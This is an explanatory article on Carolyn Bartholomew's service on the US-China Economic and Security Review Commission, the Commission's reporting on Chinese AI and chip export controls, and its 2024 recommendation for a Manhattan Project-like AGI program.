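# Carolyn Bartholomew, the US-China Commission and its call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

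## Carolyn Bartholomew's career and her place on the US-China Commission

Carolyn Bartholomew is an American lawyer and former congressional aide who chaired the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission, or USCC) for its 2023 report cycle, the year of hearings and drafting that ends in an annual report to Congress. She is not among the twelve commissioners who approved the 2024 report, which asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Anyone who remembers her as chair could easily credit or blame her for that recommendation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) lists Robin Cleveland as chairman that year and Reva Price as vice chair.

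Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. The Manhattan Project was the wartime program in which the US government and its private contractors built the first atomic bombs. Export controls are rules that ban selling listed goods and technology abroad or require a license to do so. In this context, they mostly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them.

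### What the Commission is

Congress created the Commission on 30 October 2000 in that year's defense authorization act. The Commission was originally called the United States-China Security Review Commission, and Congress added "Economic and" to the name in 2003. It partly succeeded the Trade Deficit Review Commission, and the act provided for it to take over staff, materials and offices from that body after the older commission delivered its final report. Under its published charter, the Commission's purpose is to monitor, investigate and report to Congress on what trade and economic ties with China mean for US national security.

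Each report must cover a fixed list of subjects. The list had eight subjects in 2009 and has had eleven since a 2014 amendment, ranging from weapons proliferation and energy to the safety of imported food and drugs. AI is not named on the list but falls under related subjects, such as the movement of advanced technology and research to China, the adequacy of US export control laws, Chinese cyber operations and the modernization of China's military.

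The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each appoint three commissioners to two-year terms, according to the Commission's *About Us* page. Because each chamber has one leader from each party, there are usually six Democratic and six Republican appointees. The leaders must first consult the senior members of the armed services committees and of the committees that handle trade, and they must choose people with expertise in national security and US-China relations. Terms are staggered and end on 31 December. The charter sets no limit on reappointment, so some commissioners, including Bartholomew, have stayed for well over a decade.

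### How a report comes about

The 2023 cycle, the last one Bartholomew chaired, is a fair example of the routine. Commissioners held seven public hearings and took testimony from 67 expert witnesses, according to the Commission's *2023 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2023). One of the seven dealt with China's pursuit of defense technologies and the implications for export controls. Government agencies, foreign officials and outside experts also briefed the members, sometimes in classified sessions, and a delegation went to Belgium, Germany and Lithuania. (The workload varies. In the 2009 cycle, also under Bartholomew, there were eight hearings, one of them in Rochester, New York, and more than 80 witnesses.)

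A nonpartisan professional staff then writes drafts, which the commissioners review and edit together in public. The Commission was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a law on openness in advisory bodies, until Congress removed the exemption in November 2005. For the 2023 report, the Federal Register's *Notice of Open Public Meetings* (2023) listed eight days for editing between 22 June and 5 October, three of them only "as needed". In *Statement to Members of the Public Attending This Meeting* (2010), Daniel Slane, then the Commission's chairman, told visitors that they could file written statements and inspect the drafts, but that the procedures did not allow them to speak.

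The members vote at the end of each cycle. A majority of members makes a quorum, and each member, including the chair, has one vote. All twelve voted for the 2023 report and its 30 recommendations, and they marked ten of those as the most important for Congress. The 2024 cycle had six hearings, 59 witnesses and 32 recommendations, and the vote was again unanimous. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, said that the commissioners had voted on which ten to single out as particularly important. The call for an AGI program is the first of those ten.

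The Commission's recommendations are not binding. Its charter requires it to deliver a report by 1 December each year, in classified and unclassified form, with recommendations for Congress or the president. Commissioners can hold hearings, administer oaths and request information directly from the Defense Department and the CIA, but they cannot write a regulation, fund a program or place a government order. A recommendation has practical effect only if Congress passes a law or the executive branch acts under its existing powers, and the charter does not require either to reply. Cleveland hoped the 2024 recommendations would be "welcomed, debated, and addressed".

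### From congressional staff to the Commission

Bartholomew has a bachelor's degree from the University of Minnesota, a master's in anthropology from Duke University and a law degree from Georgetown, and she is a member of the California bar. Before joining the Commission, she worked in Congress. She was a legislative assistant to Representative Bill Richardson and worked on the professional staff of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. She also served as counsel, legislative director and chief of staff to Nancy Pelosi, who later became Speaker of the House.

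In these jobs she worked on foreign policy, including US-China trade, human rights and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. She also led efforts to set up and fund global AIDS programs, and joined the first presidential delegation to Africa on the effects of HIV/AIDS on children. The broadcaster Radio Free Asia, whose board she later chaired, credits her in its biography with leading work on human rights and civil society around the world. The biography does not name particular bills, so it is better evidence of the subjects she worked on than of her influence on any one China policy.

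Bartholomew also served much of her time on the Commission as Pelosi's appointee. Pelosi reappointed her in December 2007, according to a 2009 Commission fact sheet, and again in a letter of 9 December 2013, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Communication from the Democratic Leader* (2013).

The Commission's *Former Commission Members*, a list of members and officers by cycle, includes Bartholomew in twenty consecutive cycles, from 2004 through 2023.

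| Report cycle | Bartholomew's position | Other officers |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Member | Roger Robinson (chair), Richard D'Amato (vice chair) |
| 2005 | Member | Richard D'Amato (chair), Roger Robinson (vice chair) |
| 2006 | Vice chair | Larry Wortzel (chair) |
| 2007 | **Chair** | Daniel Blumenthal (vice chair) |
| 2008 | Vice chair | Larry Wortzel (chair) |
| 2009 | **Chair** | Larry Wortzel (vice chair) |
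| 2010 | Vice chair | Daniel Slane (chair) |
| 2011–2015 | Member | William Reinsch or Dennis Shea (chair) |
| 2016 | Vice chair | Dennis Shea (chair) |
| 2017 | **Chair** | Dennis Shea (vice chair) |
| 2018 | Vice chair | Robin Cleveland (chair) |
| 2019 | **Chair** | Robin Cleveland (vice chair) |
| 2020 | Vice chair | Robin Cleveland (chair) |
| 2021 | **Chair** | Robin Cleveland (vice chair) |
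| 2022 | Member | Alex Wong (chair), Kimberly Glas (vice chair) |
| 2023 | **Chair** | Alex Wong (vice chair) |
| 2024 | Not a member | Robin Cleveland (chair), Reva Price (vice chair) |

That makes six cycles as chair and six as vice chair. Radio Free Asia's biography gives five as chair and six as vice chair. Five was correct through the 2021 cycle, so the sentence was most likely written before she became chair again for 2023 and hasn't been corrected since.

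The charter lets the members choose the chair and vice chair and does not mention party. In practice, the two offices seem to be split between the two parties' appointees. In eleven of the twelve cycles in which Bartholomew held one of them, the other went to Wortzel, Blumenthal, Slane, Shea or Cleveland, all of whom Republican leaders had appointed, according to the 2009 fact sheet. She and Cleveland swapped offices three times between 2018 and 2021. The members chose her unanimously as vice chair for 2008 and as chair for 2009.

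Bartholomew appears to have left because her term ended. The notice of her appointment printed beside the Congressional Record's *Communication from the Republican Leader* (2019) gives an expiry date of 31 December 2021, and another two-year term would have ended in December 2023. Wong, Robert Borochoff and James Mann also left between the two cycles. The four new commissioners for 2024 were Leland Miller, Cliff Sims, Jonathan Stivers and Michael Kuiken, who says he put forward the AGI recommendation. The other eight, including Jacob Helberg, stayed on, so the Commission that called for an AGI program was largely the one Bartholomew had chaired a year earlier, though she no longer had a vote.

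### What a chair is answerable for

The chair's formal powers are mostly administrative. The chair calls the Commission's meetings, opens and adjourns the editing sessions, may hire temporary help and, like the vice chair, may authorize foreign travel. The chair and vice chair also sign the letter that sends the report to Congress. Bartholomew signed that letter with Wortzel in 2009 and with Wong in 2023, both times "on behalf of" the Commission. Because the signatures certify what the members agreed, they are little evidence of what either signatory would have written alone.

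Bartholomew was vice chair under Wortzel when the Commission launched its 2006 report. In *Statement of Vice Chairman Carolyn Bartholomew*, her remarks at the launch, she noted that all twelve commissioners had approved the report and called this "a testament to the spirit of cooperation among the six Democrats and six Republicans" (Bartholomew, 2006). She also attributed their agreement to Wortzel's work and to the seriousness of the challenges China raised, which she believed called for an American consensus.

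She then said that Chinese officials had told visiting commissioners they could not control counterfeiting, yet had prevented any counterfeiting of the logos for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. She warned that the US car industry, already cutting jobs and production, would weaken further as China built up its own car exports, and that some American defense capabilities relied on the same skills and manufacturers. In her view, the Chinese government was failing to act as a responsible power on "critical issue after critical issue".

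It is fair to quote those sentences as Bartholomew's views. The text of the 2006 report cannot be attributed to her in the same way, because twelve people edited and adopted it and she had one vote. A unanimous vote shows that each member could accept the document as a whole, but it does not show who proposed what or whether each member favored every line.

A chair should arguably be held to a somewhat higher standard than an ordinary member. If Wortzel's work helped produce unanimity in 2006, as Bartholomew thought, then a chair who brokers agreement has some say over what the agreement contains, and presumably she did too in 2023. But the published reports do not separate a chair's contribution from anyone else's, so it is safest to attribute the 2023 text to the Commission under her chairmanship and the 2024 text to the Commission after she had left.

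### Radio Free Asia, and her views on AGI

Bartholomew joined the board of Radio Free Asia in September 2021. Congress funds the broadcaster, which provides news to audiences in China, North Korea, Myanmar and other countries without a free press. The board unanimously approved her as its chair at a January meeting, according to Radio Free Asia's *RFA Welcomes Carolyn Bartholomew as New Board Chair*. The announcement is undated, but it refers to a 25th anniversary the previous fall, and Radio Free Asia first broadcast in September 1996, so the meeting must have been in January 2022. She was still a commissioner then, and she chaired the Commission again the following year.

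Radio Free Asia's biography, also undated, still lists her as board chair. If she holds the post today, she chairs a much smaller organization. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that attempts to cancel Radio Free Asia's grant and a lapse in federal funding had forced it to lay off 80 percent of its US workforce and to stop publishing on 31 October 2025. It has since resumed some work. In an anniversary statement, Radio Free Asia (2026) described language teams working on contract, a limited shortwave service funded by the organization itself, and a two-year plan to rebuild, starting with the Korean and Mandarin desks.

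A web search found no public comments by Bartholomew on AGI or on the 2024 recommendation. The search did not separately cover AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and she may well have spoken about any of these subjects somewhere less visible. Her views on them are unknown, and her long service on the Commission and criticism of Beijing are not good grounds for guessing.

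## What the Commission reported on Chinese AI and chip export controls

The Commission was taking evidence on China's advanced computing seven years before it called for an AGI program, and Bartholomew chaired it for four of those years. At first, the Commission treated AI as one of many technologies. By 2026 AI had its own chapter, and the Commission was proposing rules for both AI models and the chips used to train them.

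### The hearings from 2017 to 2024

The Commission held *China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech*, a hearing on computing, robotics and biotechnology, on 16 March 2017. Its *Hearings Archives* links the hearing to the industrial policies in China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020. The transcript lists Bartholomew as chairman, but the agenda lists opening remarks by two other commissioners, Daniel Slane and Katherine Tobin. The hearing is therefore weak evidence of her views on technology.

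Snell (2017), in *Intersect360 Research Testimony on China's Pursuit of HPC World Domination*, described the supercomputing market to the commissioners and then compared national programs. The roboticist Henrik Christensen testified that Americans had invented industrial robots but that Japan, Germany and China now made many of them. He added that the United States had been the largest market for the robots until 2013, according to a summary by the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering (2017).

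The hearing contributed to *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology*, a chapter of that year's report that also covered AI and nanotechnology. The chapter described industrial plans that gave the Chinese government, rather than the market, the central role in turning Chinese firms into world leaders. The Commission asked Congress to have the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, identify where the US was falling behind China and draw up a strategy, with an update every two years.

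Bartholomew also chaired the next hearing on the subject, on 7 June 2019, which covered AI, new materials, new energy and "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI, because the US still had structural advantages in research and in the basic layers of the industry. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, described its work on AI. After the hearing, the Commission recommended, among other things, a study of Chinese influence in the international bodies that set standards for new technologies.

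The US imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. At the hearing on defense technologies on 13 April 2023, the commissioners asked what China's progress meant for American and allied export controls and investment screening. Bartholomew had left the Commission before its February 2024 hearing on "Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition", which preceded the report with the AGI recommendation.

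### How a chip control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the tightening of controls on advanced chips to 2018 and describes the main aims as keeping the US lead and slowing China down.

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai ordered a thousand H200s, a data center chip from Nvidia, in the summer of 2026. The order would have gone through roughly these steps:

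1. Nvidia checks the chip against a performance threshold. The usual measure is "total processing performance": trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 manages about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of roughly 15,800. BIS set the main threshold at 4,800 in October 2023, so the chip needs a license for China.
2. Nvidia checks the customer against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. A listed buyer may need a license even for much weaker products, and BIS often refuses.
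3. Nvidia applies for the license. BIS used to presume that it would deny such requests. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026) from January, it decides case by case for chips below a second, higher limit, which the H200 meets. The applicant must certify, with data, that the sale won't delay any US customer's order.
4. The chips travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where customs collects a 25 percent tariff and the chips undergo a security review. Only then can they go to China. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the government built this arrangement out of two separate laws, one on tariffs and one on export licenses.

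Under the foreign direct product rule, some goods made abroad are subject to US export licensing if their makers used certain US technology or software, or a plant with US equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the controls just by designing its own chip and having a Taiwanese factory make it.

There are still ways around the export controls. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market to stay below the original 2022 limits, which also took into account how fast chips could exchange data. BIS dropped that test a year later, which brought the H800 under the controls too. A simpler way is to keep the chips in a third country and rent them over the internet. No chips then enter China, and the rules largely allowed Chinese developers to do this until November 2026.

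The January rule also kept the presumption of denial for the foreign offices of companies headquartered in China. Oddly, this meant a Chinese company's order for delivery to Malaysia faced a stricter test than its order for delivery to Shanghai. BIS was presumably concerned about diversion, since an overseas data center is harder to monitor.

### The recommendations of 2024 and 2025

The fourth of the ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report dealt with export controls, and much of it concerned staffing at BIS. The Commission wanted money for BIS to hire more in-house experts and enforcement agents, buy commercial datasets, and work more closely with the national laboratories.

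The Commission also asked that BIS be required to give the relevant congressional committees all relevant information about any export license for a company on the Entity List within 30 days of approving it. Congress could not stop a sale this way, because the license would already have been issued, but members could question officials about it while the goods were still being shipped.

The most ambitious part was a joint task force under the national security adviser, with its own budget and staff from Commerce, Defense, State, Treasury, Energy and the intelligence agencies. It would assess whether existing controls worked and advise on new ones, including how to limit the cost to the American and allied economies. The request suggests that the commissioners did not think the government was measuring the effects of its own policy well, two years after the main chip controls began.

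The report found that the United States led in most inputs to AI, but that China had found some ways to innovate around the export controls.

The 2025 report was sharper in tone than the previous year's. It described China's evasion of controls and sanctions as "systematic and persistent" and proposed merging several agencies into one "economic statecraft" body. These include BIS and the Treasury office that runs sanctions, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Commission also wanted to move from selling advanced chips to renting them, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Renting lets the owner cut off a customer, which Nvidia can't do once a chip is in a Chinese data center. This only works if the owner is willing to check who is using the chips, and there was no assurance of that in the rental market that had developed in Southeast Asia.

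### The 2026 report

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026, when Randall Schriver was chair and Michael Kuiken was vice chair. The report's eighth chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's effort to control the AI "stack", the layers of technology from chips and software up to finished models.

The report found that Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan processors still trail the best from Nvidia and its American rival AMD. According to Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, the report identified China's weaknesses in top-end chipmaking, memory and chipmaking tools, and its lack of a match for CUDA, the Nvidia software many AI developers rely on. The report called the resulting gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls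 on advanced chips".

That is a strong causal claim from a body that has long argued for such controls, but the report also cites evidence from Chinese buyers. 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reported that procurement records from 2019 to 2025 show units linked to the Chinese military repeatedly seeking Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, recently obtained H200s and rented computing power. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the military wants such chips for "intelligentised warfare", its term for building AI into weapons, command and logistics. Military buyers would have little reason to take the legal risk if domestic chips were good enough, but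 the records also show that some restricted chips get past the controls.

The Commission's main proposal on chips is to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the licensing system. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale doesn't take up manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) says this would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor) and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor.

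Much of this was already a licensing condition. According to the law firm Pillsbury, applicants under the January rule have to address the foundry capacity that serves American customers, as well as promise that US orders won't be delayed. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) praised the rule at the time and compared it to the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would also put American buyers first. The Commission's version would be more permanent, because an administration can rewrite a regulation far more easily than it can repeal a statute. It would also name memory and packaging, which can be scarce even when factories have plenty of capacity to make the processors.

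The certification protects American supply and limits China only indirectly. If Nvidia had chips to spare, it could truthfully certify a very large sale.

#### Open-weight models

Chip controls do not restrict AI models that are already public. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a research paper for the Commission, found that most Chinese labs publish their models this way and charge far less for their high-end products than foreign competitors do. Wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

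The 2026 report proposed independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations for Chinese open-weight models used in the United States for critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. It also recommended more disclosure of where a model comes from. These measures are much narrower than a ban, since a company could still build an ordinary shopping assistant on Qwen.

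Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that supports the Commission's concern but raises a problem for its remedy. The report found that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It compared this to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked. It also found that the models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A security assessment is only as reliable as its tests, so the Commission's proposal depends on someone developing better ones. Time limits help a little, since they would require reassessment as the tests improve.

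### Where US controls stand in late 2026

Two days before the Commission's report, BIS issued an interim final rule that Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) calls the agency's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term. The rule stops Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centers. It also requires licenses for five more countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

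Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the department's move as the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with an executive at Megaspeed. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Later in November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

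Direct sales have also stopped for now. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the third quarter, but its interim chief executive said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Stan. Rhodium Group treats a rollback of the H200 licenses as something the government might still do, which suggests that the January licensing policy remains in place and that sales could resume unless it changes.

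Several bills are pending, including the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says they aim to close gaps in the rules, but it questions how effective controls can be in the long run, given smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and the cost to US firms.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American hardware would be better. The argument has some merit. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for a national effort toward "self-reliance" in AI. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the emphasis on AI sovereignty as fairly recent and says that many in China have called for a sanction-proof AI industry in response to US policy.

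Sales figures also fit the argument. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips delivered in China in 2025, or 41 percent, according to IDC figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's share was 55 percent, down from a claimed 95 percent before the sanctions. Huawei alone shipped about 812,000 chips and expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026.

But the controls can't be the origin of the policy, because the Commission was already describing state plans to create Chinese leaders in computing and AI in 2017, a year before the US began tightening its chip rules. Beijing also pushes data centers to buy Chinese chips, so it's doubtful that more American sales would keep China dependent for long. Market share is a poor measure of progress in any case. If Nvidia can't sell its best products, local firms will gain share even if their chips don't improve,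 and counting chips gives weak and strong ones equal weight.

Measures of computing power look much worse for China. Late in 2025 TrendForce, a market research firm, summarized a report that estimated that the best American AI chips performed about five times as well as the best Chinese ones, and that the gap would grow to about seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Huawei had no plans for a chip better than the H200 before the end of 2027. Manufacturing is another constraint. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than Taiwan's TSMC, and Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that making an Ascend processor takes about eight months, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC.

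Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from almost 3 times to 9 times. On these figures, Nvidia's lead in total computing power shrinks from a bit over 200 times to about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, giving it about as much memory as Nvidia, it would still have only about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

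None of this shows what would have happened without controls. Rhodium Group comes closest to testing that by comparing two scenarios. In one, the US takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent computing power from large American cloud companies, which is broadly similar to the Commission's 2025 rental idea. In the other, the US strictly controls chips and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. The figures are the projected ratios of computing power installed in the US to the total available to Chinese firms in 2030.

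| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

The self-sufficiency argument is strongest if strict controls cause the fast growth and a transactional policy prevents it. On these estimates, the American lead in 2030 would then be five times under either policy. Strict controls would still give the US a much larger lead in the meantime, at 12 times in 2027 against 7 under a transactional policy. Their benefit would be gone by 2030, but they would not leave the US worse off.

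That comparison favors export controls in two ways. First, it assumes that the government can enforce them, and its record of doing so is poor. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China anyway. Second, the comparison stops in 2030. A Chinese industry able to make its own advanced chips at scale would matter most after that, when Washington would have much less left to withhold.

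## The 2024 recommendation: what it asked for, who proposed it and what followed

In the first key recommendation of its 2024 report, the Commission asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation, which is fewer than 150 words long, was about speeding up the United States, whereas export controls are an attempt to slow China down.

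The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the money to use it, with leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in "the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority under US defense rules.

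Multiyear authority would let an agency commit in 2025 to buying computing power through 2029, and a company could borrow against that contract to build a data center. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, and without this authority they generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated.

The commissioners did not specify who would own the AGI system. "Acquiring" could mean that the government buys or controls one, or only that some American company has one. The request for contracting authority ends with the looser goal of "U.S. AGI leadership", which fits private ownership. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who says he proposed the idea, later said he would rather have "the United States government with this capability".

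### What a DX rating does

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System has two ratings, DO and DX. A supplier must generally accept a rated order on its usual terms. If it can't deliver everything on time, it must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated orders. DO is the ordinary rating for military purchases. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programs it considers most urgent, such as the Trident nuclear missile.

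Suppose an American supplier has 10,000 accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing, ready to deliver on 1 June. Three customers have ordered a total of 15,000 for that day, and the supplier normally delivers first to whoever ordered first.

| Customer, earliest order first | Ordered | Receives if no order is rated | Receives if only the AGI contractor has a DX rating | Receives if the cloud company has one too |
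|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 7,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| University | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| AGI contractor | 6,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

A DX rating gets the AGI contractor all the chips it ordered, but the supplier still has only 10,000, so the cloud company and the university bear the shortage.

The last column shows a problem with the Commission's wording. In practice, a rating applies to orders for an approved program, but "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover nearly every large chip purchase in the country. When two DX orders conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier required delivery date or, if the dates are the same, the one it received first. The rating therefore helps each buyer less as more buyers have it.

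The rating also has limited reach abroad. The US government could make Nvidia reorder its deliveries, but it couldn't use the system to compel TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, to produce more of them. The rating was still the easiest part of the recommendation to carry out, since the secretary of defense can approve a DX program without a new law.

### A definition with two thresholds

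The Commission combined two different standards when it defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

A system could do every kind of mental work about as well as a competent professional, drafting contracts like an average lawyer and reading scans like an average radiologist. It would meet the first half of the definition, because it would be as good as people across all cognitive domains. It would fail the second half, because the best lawyers would still draft better contracts. Perhaps "human capabilities" was supposed to mean those of the best humans, but the two halves would still set different standards, since a system that drew every game against the world chess champion would be as good as the champion without surpassing them.

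On a more charitable reading, the first half is the definition and the second half is a forecast that systems matching people would soon outdo them. The journalist Garrison Lovely took the more ambitious reading in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, describing the proposal as a race to build "superintelligent" AI, the usual term for systems far better than any human.

The difference would matter a great deal to whoever ran the program, because an official paying contractors to reach AGI has to know when they have succeeded. The first to meet one standard might not be the first to meet the other, and the two could be met years apart.

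The executive summary's definition of AGI uses "surpass", but the version in USCC's *Recommendations*, a page on the Commission's website, uses "usurp the sharpest human minds". The Washington Times (2024) quoted "usurp" from the report a week after its release. The word was presumably a slip, though an unfortunate one given how many people worry about AI taking control. The Commission has kept the definition, which Luong's research paper of March 2026 included in a list of key AI concepts.

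### How much of the Manhattan Project is in it

| Feature | The Manhattan Project | The AGI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $2 billion in wartime dollars | Multiyear funding, with no amount |
| Priority | Top wartime ratings for scarce materials | DX rating |
| Contractors | DuPont, Union Carbide and others built and ran plants | AI, cloud and data center companies |
| Government laboratory | Los Alamos, on an Army site | Not mentioned |
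| Leadership | General Leslie Groves | No lead official or agency |
| Secrecy | Strict, including between parts of the project | Not mentioned |
| Safety | Physicists checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere | No condition |

The recommendation resembles the Manhattan Project in its purchasing methods and little else, and Kuiken seems to have seen it that way. He told Axios in February 2025 that the program would need "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commissioners had left the details to the executive branch. He viewed both the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project as contracts with industry.

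He was right that contractors did most of the building, but the government owned the bomb, decided who could know about it and put a single general in charge. In 2024, AI companies were already selling their best models to the public. A program that only paid them to go faster would look more like Apollo, and Lovely noted that the Commission had not called its proposal an "Apollo Project".

The recommendation didn't rule out a laboratory or secrecy rules, so an administration could still have added them. The Commission also left safety for later. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, by then the Commission's vice chair, said he wasn't worried about the administration's light approach to regulation "at this point".

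### Who proposed it

Kuiken is the commissioner most likely to have proposed the recommendation. He had worked in Congress for two decades, including as national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who appointed him to the Commission. Kuiken told Axios that when he "put this idea on the table," he told the other commissioners that they should assume China could surprise them at any time and shouldn't count on US intelligence agencies to warn them.

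Kuiken was answering a question about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI model had startled Washington a few weeks earlier, so hindsight may have affected his account. But he gave a similar reason at the report's release, before DeepSeek became famous, when he said the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first.

Jacob Helberg was another prominent advocate. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, published by Reuters on the day of the release, Tong quoted his claim that China was "racing towards AGI" and that countries quick to exploit new technology can shift the balance of power. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US government. That gave him a possible stake in a program to pay AI contractors, though it isn't evidence that Palantir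 influenced the text. Commissioners normally have outside jobs, and Leland Miller, for example, runs the research firm China Beige Book.

In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview recorded after the 2025 report came out, Kuiken said that Helberg, who also promoted the idea, and Cliff Sims had "worked with me on" the recommendation. Kuiken didn't say who wrote which part, or whether Helberg already had a similar idea before Kuiken brought it up. Helberg gave faster permits for data centers as an example of how the government could help, but the recommendation doesn't mention them.

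Robin Cleveland, the chairman, and Reva Price, the vice chair, voted for the report, as did every other commissioner, so they share responsibility for the recommendation. Their part in drafting it is unclear.

#### Where the idea came from

The Commission's website places the recommendation under the report's chapter on emerging technologies. A hearing in February 2024 covered that subject, but it is unclear whether any witness suggested an AGI program. The idea need not have come from a witness. Miller told ChinaTalk that "the commissioners drive the agenda" and that the staff push back when they think the evidence is too weak.

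Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, may also have influenced the recommendation. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The Commission's report was current as of 11 October, so its members had time to read the essays.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the company Gladstone AI, mentions both Aschenbrenner and the Commission when describing growing calls for government involvement, but doesn't claim that one influenced the other. It also notes that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, so Kuiken could have picked up the idea in many places. This is a guess, but Aschenbrenner's essays may well have helped make the idea respectable in Washington.

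### The price, and the response in Congress

The 2024 recommendation did not include a cost estimate. On 19 May 2025, Kuiken estimated that the program would need $10 billion to $30 billion over a period of years, according to The Washington Times (2025). He and Schriver were speaking at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Maintaining America's AI Edge* (2025) describes the event as partly based on the 2024 report.

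The newspaper gave no breakdown, so it is hard to know what the money would buy. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years through a venture called Stargate. Kuiken's upper figure, $30 billion, is 6 percent of that. It could pay for secure government computing or for research that companies neglect, but it would be a modest addition to what companies already planned to spend on reaching AGI.

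Schriver's remarks at the same event fit this smaller role. He expected the private sector to remain "the lead generator of technological advance" and wanted the government to change how it buys technology. He said taxpayers might have to contribute too.

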